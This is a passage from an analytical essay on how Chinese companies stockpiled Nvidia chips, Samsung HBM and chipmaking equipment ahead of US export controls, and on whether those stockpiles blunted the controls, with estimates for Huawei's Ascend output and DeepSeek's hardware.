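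Tencent reported its results on 15 November 2023, two days before the rule had been due to take effect. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had "one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China". Bloomberg reported that Tencent had been the first to order the H800 and had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations.

Lau was less optimistic about the rest of the business. He said the ban would affect Tencent's ability to rent out AI chips through its cloud service (Li, 2023). The Jakarta Post (2023) reported that Tencent would also have to use its chips more efficiently and look for Chinese ones. Tencent's supply of chips for Hunyuan therefore depended partly on not renting them to cloud customers.

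Baidu reported the following week, and its chief executive, Robin Li, said it had enough chips to keep developing its Ernie model for the next two years, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu forecasts AI revenue growth and limited short-term impact from US chip*. But TMTPost's *Baidu Says Chip Reserves Can Power its AI Chatbot for A Year* gave the figure as a year or two.

These statements are hard to compare with Huawei's experience. Huawei used up a processor with each phone it sold, so it could count how many it had left, whereas an accelerator that trains one version of Hunyuan can be reused to train the next. When Lau and Li said that their chips would last, they must have meant that the chips would be powerful enough for the models they planned, which depends on how ambitious those models were.

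Suppose a company's chips can train this year's model in two months. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, next year's model would take ten months on the same chips, and the one after that more than four years. On these assumptions, a fixed set of chips would be enough for about "a couple more generations" at the frontier. To go further, the company would have to find more efficient methods or let its models fall behind, and neither executive promised to keep up with American developers.

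Baidu's and Tencent's purchases suggest that they wanted more chips than they had. Fortune (2023) reported that Baidu had already ordered 1,600 of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators. That order was tiny next to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and was perhaps a trial. Tencent was one of the three companies that asked Nvidia for a million H20s before April 2025, less than a year and a half after Lau had said it had enough.

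That request doesn't show that Lau misled anyone, because he had spoken about developing one model and had warned of a shortage in the cloud business. He also spoke before the jump in Chinese demand that followed the rise of DeepSeek, which trained its model on H800s. But investors who took "enough chips" to mean that Tencent could do without Nvidia for several years would have been wrong.

### What an undelivered order is worth

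Lau said Tencent had a large inventory because it was first in the queue for the H800. An early order is valuable if it leads to an early delivery, but until the chips arrive, the buyer depends on a deadline that the government can move.

The deadline may also depend on something other than delivery. In May 2020 it depended on the start of production, so if TSMC had begun only one of two Huawei orders due in August, it might have been allowed to deliver only that one. In October 2023 Nvidia's chips had to leave before the rule took effect, regardless of how far production had got. A buyer that fears an export control therefore can't treat all its orders as equally secure. Chips already in its own country are safe from a rule on shipments, and chips in production may be safe if there is a grace period, but an order for next year offers little protection.

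An order can even leave the buyer worse off. At the end of 2020, Huawei had provisions of CNY15.4 billion for losses on supplier contracts that it could not cancel. It had committed to buying parts that it might not be able to use. A customer that can cancel avoids this risk, but its supplier then has less reason to reserve capacity for it.

Three cases are too few to establish whether governments allow more time when a supplier stands to lose more. The US gave TSMC four months to finish chips it had begun making to HiSilicon's designs, which would presumably have been worthless to anyone else. It gave Nvidia about a week in 2023, when Nvidia had other customers waiting. Those two cases fit the pattern, but in April 2025 the US stopped shipments of the H20, a chip made for China, even though Nvidia expected this to cost it up to $5.5 billion. A cautious buyer would plan for no grace period.

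## 2024: stockpiles of memory and processor dies for Huawei's accelerators

After October 2023, Nvidia could no longer sell Chinese customers anything close to its best accelerator. It could still sell them the H20, and reportedly shipped about a million in 2024, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 study by the think tank CSIS. But an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's computing power, while Huawei's Ascend 910C has nearly 80%. Chinese AI companies that wanted more powerful chips therefore needed Huawei to make more of them.

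Huawei was short of processor dies and memory for its accelerators. Packaging was less of a problem, since Chinese companies had done it for foreign customers for decades. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), could make the dies, but it used most of its advanced capacity for other chips, such as phone processors. CSIS's sources also said that only about one in five of the dies SMIC made for Huawei's Ascend accelerators worked fully. No Chinese company could make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity. But until the end of 2024 no US rule barred the sale of HBM to China as a whole, so it was the obvious part to buy early.

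Memory is also cheaper to store than a finished accelerator, because it earns no revenue until it is packaged with a processor die. Huawei could not have immediately packaged all the memory it was buying, so storing it cost little beyond interest and the risk that the memory would go out of date.

### Thirteen million stacks

Chinese companies began buying more HBM early in 2024. That August, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were stockpiling HBM because they expected US restrictions. One unnamed source said that about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year came from China. This figure covers all Chinese purchases, including memory that went straight into new chips. The sources found it hard to estimate how much was in storage.

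The buyers turned to Samsung because American AI companies had already booked most of the other makers' output, and Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023. The Chinese companies mostly wanted HBM2E, which was two generations old. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Samsung had HBM2E to sell because it had won little business from Western accelerator designers. The Chinese purchases therefore probably took little supply away from other accelerator makers, unlike most early buying in this market.

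Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million memory stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The US announced its restrictions on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. They estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks that month, enough memory for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs.

These figures are analysts' estimates. When Reuters asked in 2024, Samsung declined to comment on its Chinese sales and Huawei did not respond. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stored enough HBM for at least a year of planned production, which is consistent with the SemiAnalysis figure but much less precise.

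The December number looks high for a single month. Chips take months to make, so Samsung must have had most of those stacks in stock or in production before the announcement. That is possible, because Bloomberg had reported the US plan in August. The number may also cover a longer period, since Patel and colleagues say Samsung exported all it could "in that one quarter".

Samsung had good reason to ship as much as possible to China before the deadline because, unlike Nvidia in 2023, it had few other customers for the goods.

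### The scarcest part sets the limit

Huawei also had a stock of TSMC-made processor dies, which it had obtained through an intermediary in breach of US export controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that there were about 2.9 million, while government officials told CSIS there were more than two million.

An Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM. The 2.9 million dies were therefore enough for 1.45 million chips, and the 13 million stacks for about 1.6 million. The smaller number sets the limit, so Huawei would run out of dies with 1.4 million stacks left over. Packaging reduces the total further. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived it, which would leave about 1.09 million working chips. As a formula:

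working chips = share that survive packaging × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8)

The result depends on whose estimates one uses, and on how many dies SMIC adds:

| Dies | HBM stacks | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Working chips at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million from TSMC | 13 million | 1.45 million | 1.63 million | 1.09 million |
| 2 million from TSMC (CSIS) | 13 million | 1 million | 1.63 million | 0.75 million |
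| 2.9 million from TSMC, 1 million from SMIC | 13 million | 1.95 million | 1.63 million | 1.22 million |
| 2.9 million from TSMC | 10.4 million | 1.45 million | 1.3 million | 0.98 million |

In the third row, a million extra dies produce only about 130,000 more working chips, because the memory runs out. Huawei needed only 350,000 more dies to use up the leftover memory, and any beyond that would have been useless until it got more memory. By CSIS's figures, one SMIC wafer has room for about 80 Ascend dies, of which 16 work fully, so 350,000 dies would take about 22,000 wafers. SMIC was making about 20,000 wafers a month with the process that Ascend dies require, so a little over a month of that output would have been enough if all of it had gone to Ascend dies.

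The last row shows that memory may have been the scarcer part from the beginning. The 13 million stacks include those acquired by all Chinese companies. In a 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. Huawei would then have had 10.4 million stacks, too few for the dies it had.

The Chinese government seems to have regarded memory as the main problem too. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to the machines that print circuits on silicon.

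Huawei used its dies in both the 910C, which has two, and the older 910B, which has one die and half the memory. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) divides the 2.9 million TSMC dies between 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That makes 1.85 million accelerators, compared with 1.45 million if every die went into a 910C, but the total memory requirement is still 11.6 million stacks and the computing power is roughly the same. A count of Ascend accelerators can therefore rise or fall just because Huawei changed the mix of the two models.

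Better packaging has the same effect as a larger stockpile. If the share of 910Cs that survive packaging rose from 75% to 85%, Huawei would get 145,000 more working chips from the same 2.9 million dies.

By SemiAnalysis's figures, the two stockpiles together were equal in computing power to about 860,000 H100s. That is nearly six times the computing power of the million H20s that Chinese companies wanted in 2025, and about 4% of the world's compute stock at the end of that year. This estimate assumes that Huawei's chips perform as well as their peak rates suggest. When DeepSeek tested the 910C for running models, it reportedly got about 60% of an H100's performance, and it found the chip unattractive for training.

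### How long the memory lasted

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. They estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. They expected output to fall in 2026, when China's main memory maker, CXMT, would supply only about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

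Epoch AI estimates that Huawei still had about 2.8 million memory stacks at the start of 2026, enough for about 280,000 working 910Cs. It starts with the 10.4 million stacks and subtracts about 7.6 million used to make about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, assuming 80% of chips survived packaging. Based on SemiAnalysis's production figures, Huawei used about 600,000 stacks a month in 2025. At that rate, the remaining stacks would last between four and five months.

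That remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei had received 60% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have started 2026 with almost none, and the SemiAnalysis forecast would have been correct. It is also odd for a company that is short of memory to end the year with millions of stacks in storage, unless it was deliberately rationing them.

Foreign memory also kept reaching China after the ban. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the memory arriving in 2025 saved Huawei from using about 150,000 chips' worth of its stockpile, which would bring the number of 910Cs it could build in 2026 to 430,000.

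Press reports from late November 2026 don't show when the stockpile ran out. 聯合新聞網's *華為攻HBM晶片叫陣韓廠 明年新一款高頻寬記憶體產品將亮相*, citing Bloomberg, described China's existing stock of foreign HBM as dwindling, which suggests some was left. A few days later, unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) reported that a considerable share of the memory in Huawei's next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would come from Samsung and SK Hynix.

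That memory is unlikely to come from the 2024 stockpile. Most of the Samsung memory that Huawei stored was HBM2E, which Epoch AI notes does not fit the 950DT, the 960DT's slower predecessor. Huawei can use it only in 910Cs, a design from before the cut-off. Any company that stockpiles parts is similarly limited to building products that can use them.

All this suggests that SemiAnalysis was roughly right about the stockpile, though its timing was perhaps half a year too early. Huawei's stock of memory covered its needs for much longer than its stock of phone processors had in 2020.

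### Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026

The forecast that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 was less successful. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025, almost exactly the SemiAnalysis figure, but expects 1.5 million in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the same number as Huawei's own expectation. Epoch AI divides the total by where the memory comes from. The last column here applies its method for converting chips into H100-equivalents:

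| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 stockpile and HBM that arrived in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM that arrived in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Half of these chips, the 950PRs, contain no HBM in Epoch AI's model. The other half total 750,000, slightly fewer than Huawei made in 2025. Patel and colleagues were therefore right that a shortage of HBM would hold Huawei back. They had considered slower memory as an alternative but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei got around part of the problem by designing the 950PR for processing a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed than generating the answer.

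Computing power is growing more slowly than the number of chips. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, the 2025 output was worth about 575,000 H100-equivalents, so the 2026 total is about 50% higher, although Huawei is making nearly twice as many chips. The new chips are weaker on this measure than the 910C, so the 910Cs are 29% of the units in the table but 39% of the computing power. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the new chips' dies about 40% smaller because SMIC would otherwise have had to discard too many. Huawei's entire 2026 production is less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship.

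The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT expected to begin limited production of a newer type by the end of the year, and only 20 to 30% of what it made was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM slip into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output drops to about 1.26 million.

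It is also uncertain what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei calls it HBM of its own design, and Tom's Hardware lists it as HBM, but Huawei has not said who makes it. Epoch AI infers that it is closer to the memory in phones and laptops, based on its low speed and a picture said to show the chip. Either way, it would not come from the 2024 stockpile.

Prices also suggest that memory was scarce in 2026. In September, Reuters reported that a board with a 910C cost more than 110,000 yuan, up from about 90,000 in January. The price presumably rose because Chinese buyers could not get enough of the better chips. Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the foreign price for HBM on the grey market, so a company that had stockpiled it at 2024 prices could have made a large paper profit.

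Demand was strong enough to support those prices. In October 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China but that Huawei could not make enough even for Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Xu has an interest in saying that demand is high, but not in admitting that Huawei can't meet it.

### Buying the machines instead

A company that expects export controls may do better to buy chipmaking equipment early than to stockpile dies or memory, because a machine can keep producing dies for years, while each die or memory stack can be used in only one chip. Chinese chipmakers did this on a large scale. One of CSIS's sources described the strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can".

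SMIC bought lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, before the Dutch government restricted their export in mid-2023. CSIS reports that by the end of 2024 SMIC had enough of them to make 85,000 wafers a month of its more advanced chips, but that a shortage of American machines for etching, coating and inspection limited its output. Other Chinese companies had bought more of this American equipment than they could use, and SMIC acquired some of it around the beginning of 2025. It then aimed to increase its output of the wafers used for Ascend chips from 20,000 to 50,000 a month by the end of 2025.

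At 16 working dies per wafer, an extra 30,000 wafers a month would yield 480,000 dies. If SMIC used all of those wafers for Ascends, it would make as many dies as the entire TSMC stockpile in about six months. But if all 50,000 wafers a month went to Ascends, they would yield enough dies for 400,000 910Cs, which would need 3.2 million stacks of HBM. Production at that rate would use up China's entire 2024 memory stockpile in four months.

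The buyers had time to stockpile because governments did not coordinate their export controls. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often matched US equipment controls about six months later, or not at all. Chinese companies used the delay to place rush orders for years' worth of machines, and several Japanese suppliers came to earn more than 40% of their revenue in China. CXMT bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the US to put it on the Entity List, which had still not happened by September 2025. CXMT could use the equipment anyway because it was expanding, whereas an unneeded stock of finished chips might have been wasted.

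Sales figures alone can't show how much equipment Chinese companies bought early. Besi, which makes machines that bond dies together, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter, according to Epoch AI. US export controls do not cover these machines. Chinese customers may have bought them early in case the controls were extended, or they may have needed them for chips they planned to build.

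Equipment takes longer than stockpiled parts to increase chip output. A company with dies and memory in storage can package them within weeks, but a new production line has to be installed and adjusted before it makes many usable chips. The line also needs foreign servicing, spare parts and chemicals, which a government can restrict later. For example, Epoch AI expects CXMT's HBM production to grow quickly from 2026, yet estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would reach about one million H100-equivalents a year in 2028. That is only slightly more than it expects Huawei to make in 2026 with the help of the stockpile.

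## 2025: DeepSeek and the dispute over whether stockpiles blunted US controls

In December 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models of mid-2024. It had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that the US had allowed into China until October 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version trained to reason at length, and Nvidia then lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day. Some commentators thought that the US export controls didn't work, and others that Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought before the rules covered them.

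### What DeepSeek owned

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the final training run used 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran without a break. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $5.6 million, which the report says excludes earlier research and trial runs. Buying the chips would have cost about $60 million at the H800 price of $30,000 assumed earlier.

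Outsiders can't check the number of chips, but it is plausible. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) calculated that the methods DeepSeek described could produce the reported result on that hardware, and found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls. V3's design also supports DeepSeek's account. The company put much of its engineering into keeping chips computing while they exchange data, which takes longer over the H800's slow connections. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this.

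DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Only four other Chinese companies owned that many, all of them large technology firms. The US did not restrict the A100 until October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, said in 2023 that he had always wanted to run larger experiments and to find a way of describing the whole financial market. He may also have worried about export controls, but none of his known statements suggest it. High-Flyer's purchases look like an ordinary investment that also helped protect it against the later controls.

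For the rest of DeepSeek's chips there are only outside estimates. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, gave the numbers in the second column below. The third converts them, counting an A100 as about a third of an H100:

| Chip | Estimated number | H100-equivalents | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Legal until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
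| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Still legal in January 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never legal |

If these estimates are right, almost half of DeepSeek's computing power came from chips that it or its parent could have bought before the US banned them, and more than a third came from smuggled chips. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant", so either the last row is wrong or DeepSeek did not need those smuggled chips for its models.

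The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s comes from the last three rows. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that he had repeated the claim in interviews and corrected it, saying the 50,000 chips were a mix of the three models. The correction matters more than he acknowledged, because the mix has half the computing power of 50,000 H100s by the 8-bit measure.

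V3 is weaker evidence for the value of early purchases than either side assumed. On paper, 30,000 H20s have more than twice the computing power of 2,048 H800s, so DeepSeek could perhaps have trained the model on chips that were still on sale, though the H20 is a poor training chip and the run would have been less efficient than that comparison suggests. But the final run was small, equal to about four days of computing on all the chips DeepSeek reportedly owned. The early purchases probably mattered more for the preceding experiments, about which DeepSeek published much less.

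### The case that controls act with a delay

Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 did not show that the controls had failed. He said DeepSeek had "a moderate-to-large number of chips", which he guessed was a third to a half as many as the big American developers had, so a good model was unsurprising. Some of those chips were H800s, which DeepSeek had probably received before the ban. He also thought V3 was less of a leap than it seemed, because it came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and its lower cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly decline.

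Bans take effect with a delay because companies keep the chips they already have, which may be enough for a year or two. In his CSIS study, Gregory Allen attributed DeepSeek's success largely to the "lagging impact" of the first, flawed set of rules. According to his sources, US officials knew by December 2022 that Nvidia's modified chips were too capable, but didn't ban them until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in roughly that period exceeded $9 billion, enough to buy 300,000 H800s at $30,000 each, almost 150 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The true number was lower because the total includes other products.

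Allen expected the controls to hurt most when developers needed ten or a hundred times more computing power. Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that a country might smuggle in a billion dollars' worth of chips but could hardly hide buying a hundred billion dollars' worth.

Growth rates that Allen takes from Epoch AI can turn this into a rough forecast. Each year, better methods made training about three times as effective, and developers increased the computing power they used by a factor of 4.6, for a combined factor of about 14. A developer that can't add chips gains only from better methods, so it takes a year to make the progress that the frontier makes in five months. It therefore falls about seven months further behind for each year without new chips. If DeepSeek was seven to ten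 months behind in January 2025, a complete and immediate stop to new chips would have left it 16 to 19 months behind by May 2026.

Allen thought even extremely aggressive controls could not give the US a lead of more than a year or two, WorldECR (2025) reported. Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argued in May 2025 that China was quickly closing the gap in model quality while the US kept a decisive advantage in total computing power, according to a summary by the reference site Longterm Wiki. On that view, a strong Chinese model is little evidence of whether the controls work, and better measures are how many people a country can serve and how many experiments it can run.

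### The case that controls on hardware don't work

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) had called hardware controls futile in *Whack-a-Chip*, a month before V3 appeared. They argued that Chinese companies would get restricted chips by smuggling and renting, and would make up for weaker chips with better software. They also noted that companies had bought more chips when they saw that they would lose access, and did so again whenever a new rule seemed likely. They wrote that talk of restricting the H20 might lead to more stockpiling in the following months, which the request for a million H20s soon confirmed.

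V3 was the best example for the software half of the argument. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on the better H100 and performed about as well or worse. Chinese engineers seemed to have found ways to do without nine tenths of the computing time. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to be efficient.

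Allen replied that American developers were pursuing efficiency just as hard without export controls to force them, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before the controls existed. He added that the chips Nvidia couldn't sell to China went mostly to American customers, so the controls increased America's supply as well as reducing China's. Because DeepSeek had published its methods, companies with far more chips could also adopt them.

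This last point seems right to me of any method that works at all scales, but it doesn't settle the matter.

Gupta and colleagues asked whether controls keep a country from building advanced models, while Allen asked whether they keep it behind the United States. An improvement available to both countries can let China reach a given level of capability sooner without narrowing the American lead.

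### The gap between the models

Both sides could explain V3, so only later events could show which was right. The gap should have widened in 2025 and 2026 if the delayed effect was real and the controls were tight, but stayed the same or narrowed if the critics were right.

Epoch AI tracks the gap between US and Chinese models with an index that combines many tests, and CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, uses a similar method. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared models on hacking tasks. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 used preliminary scores to place it on Epoch AI's index in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The most recent estimate comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may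 fall behind*, published in late November.

| Period | Source | Comparison | Chinese lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Most of 2025 | UK institute, in Clark | Open models, hacking tasks | 6 to 10 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 |
| Mid-2026 | UK institute, in Clark | Two Chinese open models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |
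| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models generally | Up to 9 |

The gap stayed far below 16 months. In spring 2026 it was about what Amodei had estimated in January 2025, and by July it had probably narrowed a little. It may have widened again in the autumn, but even nine months would be well within the earlier range.

Some other figures make the gap look much smaller, but a percentage gap shrinks when a test becomes too easy. Business Today (2026) reported that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026 and that Stanford University's AI Index had declared the gap "effectively closed". According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on the LiveBench test after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 15% earlier in the year. In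 CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics test where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but only 32% on a set of hard hacking problems where GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

CAISI estimates both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the abilities that best fit all the results, then looks up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's ability. For V4 Pro, that model was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI is part of the US government and might like to find an American lead, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and included two that developers could not easily have trained for.

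A lag measured in months also depends on when companies release their models. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released new models, some of which they may have had for a while.

### China's computing power

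Epoch AI's estimates suggest that for most of 2025 Chinese developers did not keep increasing the computing power they used to train models. American developers did, and one might expect the same of Chinese developers if early purchases had kept them close to the frontier. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released almost a year later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2023. xAI's Grok 4 may have taken more than a hundred times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, but it scored only about two points higher on Epoch AI's index (147 against 145). Estimates for recent models are uncertain, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have been an exception, at about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

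China had enough chips for much larger training runs than DeepSeek's. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents, which together could have trained V3 in less than three hours. The critics can take DeepSeek's small runs as proof that a developer can stay within a few months of the frontier on very little hardware, and those who expected a delayed effect can take them as a sign that the controls were working, but the size of China's stock means neither reading is quite right. The chips belonged to many companies, and most were presumably busy with experiments, customers and the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. A shortage would show up first in those uses, which the published figures for final training runs leave out.

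China's share of the world's computing power is small enough to explain the gap between US and Chinese models without considering stockpiles. By the Epoch AI count given earlier, US buyers have acquired about seven times as much computing power since 2022 as Chinese buyers. At the combined growth rate of 14-fold a year, a sevenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of about nine months. That is close to the measured gap, though the match could be a coincidence. The calculation assumes that developers in both countries have equally good methods and use the same share of their chips for training.

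Chinese companies' share of the world's compute stock also seems likely to fall if China has to rely on Huawei. If world deliveries keep growing 2.5-fold a year from their level at the end of 2025, they would total about 29 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei's 880,000 would be 3% of that. Without imports or other Chinese chips, Chinese companies' share of the stock would drop from just over 5% to just under 4% in a year. They would still have close to the "millions of chips" that Amodei hoped to deny them.

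### What Chinese developers said

Liang told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This was nine months after the US banned the H800 and five months before DeepSeek released V3. He also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power as others to get the same result. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company suffered outages and stopped accepting new users for a time. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of chips was a far more likely cause.

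Smuggling points to an early shortage as well. According to reporting that CSIS cites, there was almost no large-scale demand for smuggled chips while the H800 was legal. By early 2024, a few months after the ban, smugglers were moving H100s in large numbers. Companies with enough chips in reserve would not have needed to risk buying smuggled ones, so for many buyers any delay from stockpiling lasted months at most.

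Complaints about chip shortages are weak evidence by themselves, because American companies complained too. OpenAI limited use of its GPT-4.5 model in early 2025 because it lacked chips, and Oracle's Larry Ellison described begging Nvidia's chief executive for more over dinner. Product delays are stronger evidence. In November 2026, Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters.

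### Why the evidence can't isolate the stockpiles

The forecast of a widening gap assumed that Chinese developers would receive no new chips, but they received many, including H20s. The US stopped H20 sales in 2025, allowed them again and then changed the rules once more, while Chinese companies rented more and more computing capacity abroad. A gap that stays at seven or eight months could therefore mean that chips bought earlier lasted well, or that new supply replaced them.

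Distillation also offered Chinese developers help that does not depend on chips. A developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one and so gets part of the benefit of the other company's computing power. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese companies deny it. If the accusation is true, distillation would have kept Chinese models closer to the frontier than their hardware alone allowed.

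Amodei's argument is also hard to refute because it concerns well-enforced controls. If the gap doesn't widen, he can answer that the US left a loophole open, and the critics can reply that some loophole will always exist.

Isolating the effect of early purchases requires knowing which chips trained each model and when the developer acquired them. Chinese companies rarely publish this, and DeepSeek's report gives no purchase dates. Comparing companies provides less direct evidence. If advance buying matters a great deal, the companies with the most chips in October 2023 should have pulled ahead of their Chinese rivals and then lost ground as the chips aged. Tencent said it was one of those companies, but in 2026 the best-known Chinese models came from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. This is some evidence against the importance of stockpiles, although a start-up may have rented chips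 that a larger company bought early.

The tighter US rules on rented capacity in late 2026 could provide a better test of whether stockpiles blunt the controls. If they do, developers with large stocks of chips at home should keep to their release schedules, while those that relied on foreign data centres should fall behind, as Zhipu reportedly has. But Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, so a developer that falls behind this winter may have lost access to American models as well as American chips.

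## 2025 to 2026: the H20, the H200 and rented capacity abroad

Chinese companies rushed to secure Nvidia computing power three times between early 2025 and November 2026. They ordered the H20 before Washington restricted it, sought the much more powerful H200 once Washington allowed it, and then tried to reserve rented capacity in foreign data centres. All three efforts can be measured by what share of the computing power they sought was usable after the cut-off.

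### The H20 orders of early 2025

Chinese companies placed at least $16 billion of H20 orders in the first three months of 2025, according to two people who spoke to The Information. That was almost as much as the $17 billion Nvidia had earned in China in its previous financial year. KrASIA published lower figures from Nikkei Asia. One source said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted about a million chips, ideally by the end of May, and another said their rush orders exceeded $12 billion.

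Both reports could be right, because KrASIA's figure covers three companies and The Information's covers Chinese buyers generally. Other firms may have ordered the remaining $4 billion, which would buy about 330,000 more H20s at $12,000 each, the price implied by a million chips for $12 billion. Both totals are minimums, and both measure orders, which tend to exceed what buyers need when they expect rationing.

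KrASIA reported that Nvidia delivered "several billion" dollars' worth of H20s before the restriction. Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025 show that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement stopped it, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Buyers therefore received about 38% of what they ordered if orders totalled $12 billion, or 29% if they totalled $16 billion. The true share could be a little lower, since some of those sales were presumably ordinary orders from before the rush. At $12,000 per chip, $4.6 billion of sales is about 380,000 chips, or 57,000 H100-equivalents.

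Nvidia booked a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for parts it had promised to buy. This was less than the $5.5 billion it had feared, because it could reuse some of the materials, but it was still nearly as large as H20 sales in the same quarter. A supplier that expands production for a customer who fears a ban takes on much of the customer's risk.

The customers seemed less troubled. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba, who met both companies after the restriction, told Nikkei Asia that they were "very calm" and still planned to build more data centres that year. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, said Chinese chips or rented computers could partly replace the H20 for running small and medium-sized models. He was more worried about large models, which Chinese companies trained on H100s and H800s that they had bought earlier and could not easily replace.

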